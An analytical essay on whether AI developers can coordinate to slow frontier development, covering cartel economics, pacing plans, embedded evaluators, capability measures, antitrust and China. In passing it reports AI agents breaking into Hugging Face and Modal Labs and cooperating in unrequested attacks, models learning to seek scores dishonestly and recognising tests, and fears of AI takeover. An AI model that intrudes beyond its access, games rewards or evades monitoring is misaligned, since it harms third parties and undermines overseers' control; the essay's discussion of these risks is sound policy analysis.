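Economists have long studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Each member can earn more for a while by undercutting the others. In the textbook version, n equal companies share a profit of 1 per period, so each earns 1/n per period while the agreement lasts. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one period. The others notice immediately and return to full competition, and from then on no company earns a profit.

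Let δ be the value a company places on a dollar in the next period, relative to a dollar now. For each of n companies, keeping the agreement is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + …, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − δ)). Breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore lasts only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. As the number of companies grows, each has a smaller share to lose, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

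Slow detection makes cooperation even harder. If its rivals take two periods to notice, a company that cheats collects the whole profit twice, and the agreement lasts only if δ² is at least 1 − 1/n. The minimum δ rises to 0.71 for two companies, 0.82 for three and 0.95 for ten.

The calculation also assumes that the contest never ends. If everyone knew which round was the last, each company would cheat in it, because nobody could punish it afterward. No company would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. AI developers know of no fixed last round, but some believe that the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead. If δ is 0.95, three companies can keep their agreement as long as the chance that the race ends for good in any given period is below about 30 percent. With ten companies, that chance must be below about 5 percent.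 A company that won the race by cheating would also gain much more than one period's profit.

In one respect, AI developers have a better reason to cooperate than members of a cartel, since a company that races recklessly would suffer from any catastrophe it caused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals that fear a disaster stop if they can see each other stop. An agreement would need to include only the companies close enough to the front to overtake a member that slowed down.

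### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

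A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

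The statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* did not ask anyone to slow down yet. He thinks this helped it attract so many signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in the Hugging Face intrusion a group of agents had cooperated in attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling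 dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
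3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman wrote the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Outsiders could later check Altman's promise about evaluators, but agreeing that the industry should slow down did not require Musk or Hassabis to do anything.

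Amodei also argued that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislators worked on binding rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators could help an agreement by shortening the time it takes to notice cheating. A rival can see a product launch, but not when a training run begins or which model the researchers are using. An evaluator working in the company's offices might find out within days.

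Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each works within an agreed scope, and that OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

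The comparison with banks overstates how independent AI evaluators are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that AI companies decide for themselves how much access to give, so an evaluator depends on the goodwill of the company it is checking. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

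METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed shows one way to limit the damage from secrecy. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted much of their evidence, but METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator may need to publish even less for an agreement on pacing, because rivals mainly need to know whether a developer has broken the rules.

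### What governments have done

President Trump first responded to Amodei's September essay by calling the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. On 29 September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the name does not limit the accord to systems far beyond human ability.

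The accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Meeting these deadlines would not require any company to develop AI more slowly. But if a speed limit were introduced later, auditors who already knew a company's systems could check its compliance sooner.

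Under the cartel formula, six equal companies would cooperate only if each valued the next period at least 0.83 times as much as the present one. The government can make cooperation easier by punishing companies that break their promises, but it has little power to do so because the accord is voluntary.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

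Cooperation between the United States and China has started with efforts to handle AI accidents. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps toward a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could help prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it would not require either country to slow AI development.

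### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

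Anthropic is using the six-week delay in training its next model to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, while smaller experiments continue. Business Today reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* that the company had already moved dozens of people into security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

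Amodei called a six-week delay by Anthropic very substantial. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days, or about an hour and a half for each day Anthropic waits.

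The best argument for an agreement to slow down is that each company would give up less of its position, and the public would gain more time, than if one company waited alone. Suppose Anthropic would have been the first to build a dangerous capability, ten days ahead of a rival. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, the rival gets there first and the capability arrives just ten days later than it would have. If Anthropic would have come second, its waiting doesn't delay the capability's arrival at all. In either case, Anthropic loses six weeks relative to its rival. If all the leading developers waited six weeks, the capability might arrive six weeks later without changing who was ahead.

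Anthropic's second measure applies after it trains a model that advances the frontier. For 14 days, the company will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, although safety research can go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

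The comparison is apt, because the progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it would let researchers work 10 percent faster than the previous model does, they lose a little over one day of progress by waiting 14 days to use it. If it would double their speed, they lose a week. For a 90-day wait, the losses are about 8 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI speeds up research only slightly, and a much larger effect once AI begins to accelerate its own development.

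Outsiders cannot check either measure yet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. However, the commentary gives a reason to believe in the delay, which is that Anthropic had already mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

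It is harder to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company had released new models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so customers lost nothing they were already using. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay. The rise doesn't show that they liked it, because an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

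### A limit based on perplexity

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how unsure the model is, on average, when it predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

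Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki argues that small improvements have repeatedly produced abilities nobody predicted, and he expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

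He wants developers to agree on a series of limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One such milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

The computing power used in training is easier to count than perplexity, but it can mislead regulators. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, much less than outsiders had assumed. A limit on computing power would miss gains from better methods, including the pretraining gains that a limit on perplexity would catch.

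Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's in return. But he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit, because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

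| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound".

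OpenAI's longer record supports him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have barely slowed the arrival of models that reason step by step. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness and the difficulty of comparing companies that test on different text. Pretraining has improved quickly again since the start of 2026, so the measure may be more useful now than it would have been in 2024.

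Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. One is that they could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same criticism in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, though worse than other proposals.

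Companies could also put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier because a badly designed task can teach a model to seek a high score dishonestly. He cites automated tests in which Anthropic's larger pretrained models misbehaved less, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This evidence is weaker than his table because the larger models are also better at recognizing tests, which may be why they behaved better.

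Kaplan would combine a model's scores after all training is complete, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also have evaluators inside the companies check the results and require a wait before researchers use a new model. This would be harder to game than one number but would give the parties to an agreement more to argue about. The exchange's one practical result was that each company published data it had kept secret for years, Anthropic within weeks of OpenAI.

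### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court might view them as a cartel limiting supply. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

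The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Agreeing on dates for training or release is the riskiest, and privately exchanging plans for unreleased products is also risky because it can help companies coordinate. Joint safety research and open technical standards are much safer, since courts weigh their benefits. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did, makes no agreement. Pachocki's common limits might or might not amount to an agreement, depending on whether developers promised each other to obey them or each adopted them independently.

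Amodei's proposed legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days before using a new model in research, the companies would not need to agree with one another. Congress could also exempt approved safety agreements from antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act already protects companies in this way when they act under certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government, and companies used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Any exemption would have to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily start discussing what to charge for it.

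### Two rivals with the same secret

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on a more limited problem. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

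The two companies restricted access to the findings and brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. They also joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in urging everyone to switch quickly, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

Secrecy by one company would have achieved much less, because the other could have published at any time. The case was unusually favorable to cooperation. Only two companies had to agree, each would have noticed immediately if the other had published, and neither had much to gain from publishing a way to break its customers' security. Companies that agreed to slow down would have to give up revenue, and they would find violations harder to detect.

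The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), but the companies' joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

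The two separate discoveries support her point, since a third developer may well make the same discovery. If open-weight models follow in six or seven months, as they recently have in cybersecurity, they could make it in the summer of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic should have switched by then, but many hospitals, banks and governments may not have. Mathematical discoveries could also spread on a different schedule, especially now that everyone knows this one is possible.

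### Who would gain from a speed limit

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition, a problem known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. He used the same phrase for Amodei's November 2026 plan. Albergotti (2025), who describes the 2025 dispute in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. But a sincere company can still benefit from a bad rule, so the rule's design matters more than the company's motives.

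Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, worries that smaller companies would be shut out. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules written around companies with large legal teams would let those companies "close the club behind them". He also objects that Amodei says much about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

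The objection is strongest against rules that impose a fixed cost, such as audits and long reports, because a small company has less revenue to pay for them. It is weaker against a limit on capability, which stops the leaders first and would tend to shrink their advantage as followers catch up. A rule that applies only above a high threshold would also exempt most start-ups, although it could keep them from reaching the frontier.

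In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to take this danger into account. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly, but they recommend preparing for it in ways that would not concentrate power in a few companies or put careful developers at a disadvantage. If automated research passed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want better technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

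### Whether China would overtake

Amodei says that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese developers that have not slowed would otherwise pass them. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, while also seeking agreements with the Chinese government. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to join an agreement meant to preserve an American lead.

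ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, contrary to the common assumption that China would continue at the same speed. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models and publications, and save money by using methods that others have already proved. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

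Suppose the American lead is seven months and American developers work at half speed for a year, making six months of normal progress. If Chinese developers make twelve months of progress in that year, the lead falls to one month. If they make only nine because they have less to copy, it falls to four months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. The estimate is uncertain because Chinese developers might respond by doing more original research.

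A larger lead might not make Americans more willing to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Tests have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people still describe China as catching up or winning. If the US always needs a larger lead before it can slow down, it will never slow down. Using self-improving AI to extend the lead faster would also bring on the danger that slowing down is meant to prevent.

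### Whether pacing is enough

Other critics think the proposals are much too weak. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, believes that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about such disasters expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. But if Christiano is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would give researchers far too little time.

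Amodei opposes a full pause, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite one that included everyone. His answer would separate his doubts about cooperation from his belief that AI is worth building soon. If he objects only because he doubts others would stop, better ways of verifying a pause could change his mind.

A pause might be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development. Any large training run would break a pause, so an inspector would only have to find one. To enforce a limit on pace, the inspector would also have to judge how capable the resulting model was, and OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how to measure capability. But a company would have more to gain from cheating during a pause, because it would be the only one advancing.
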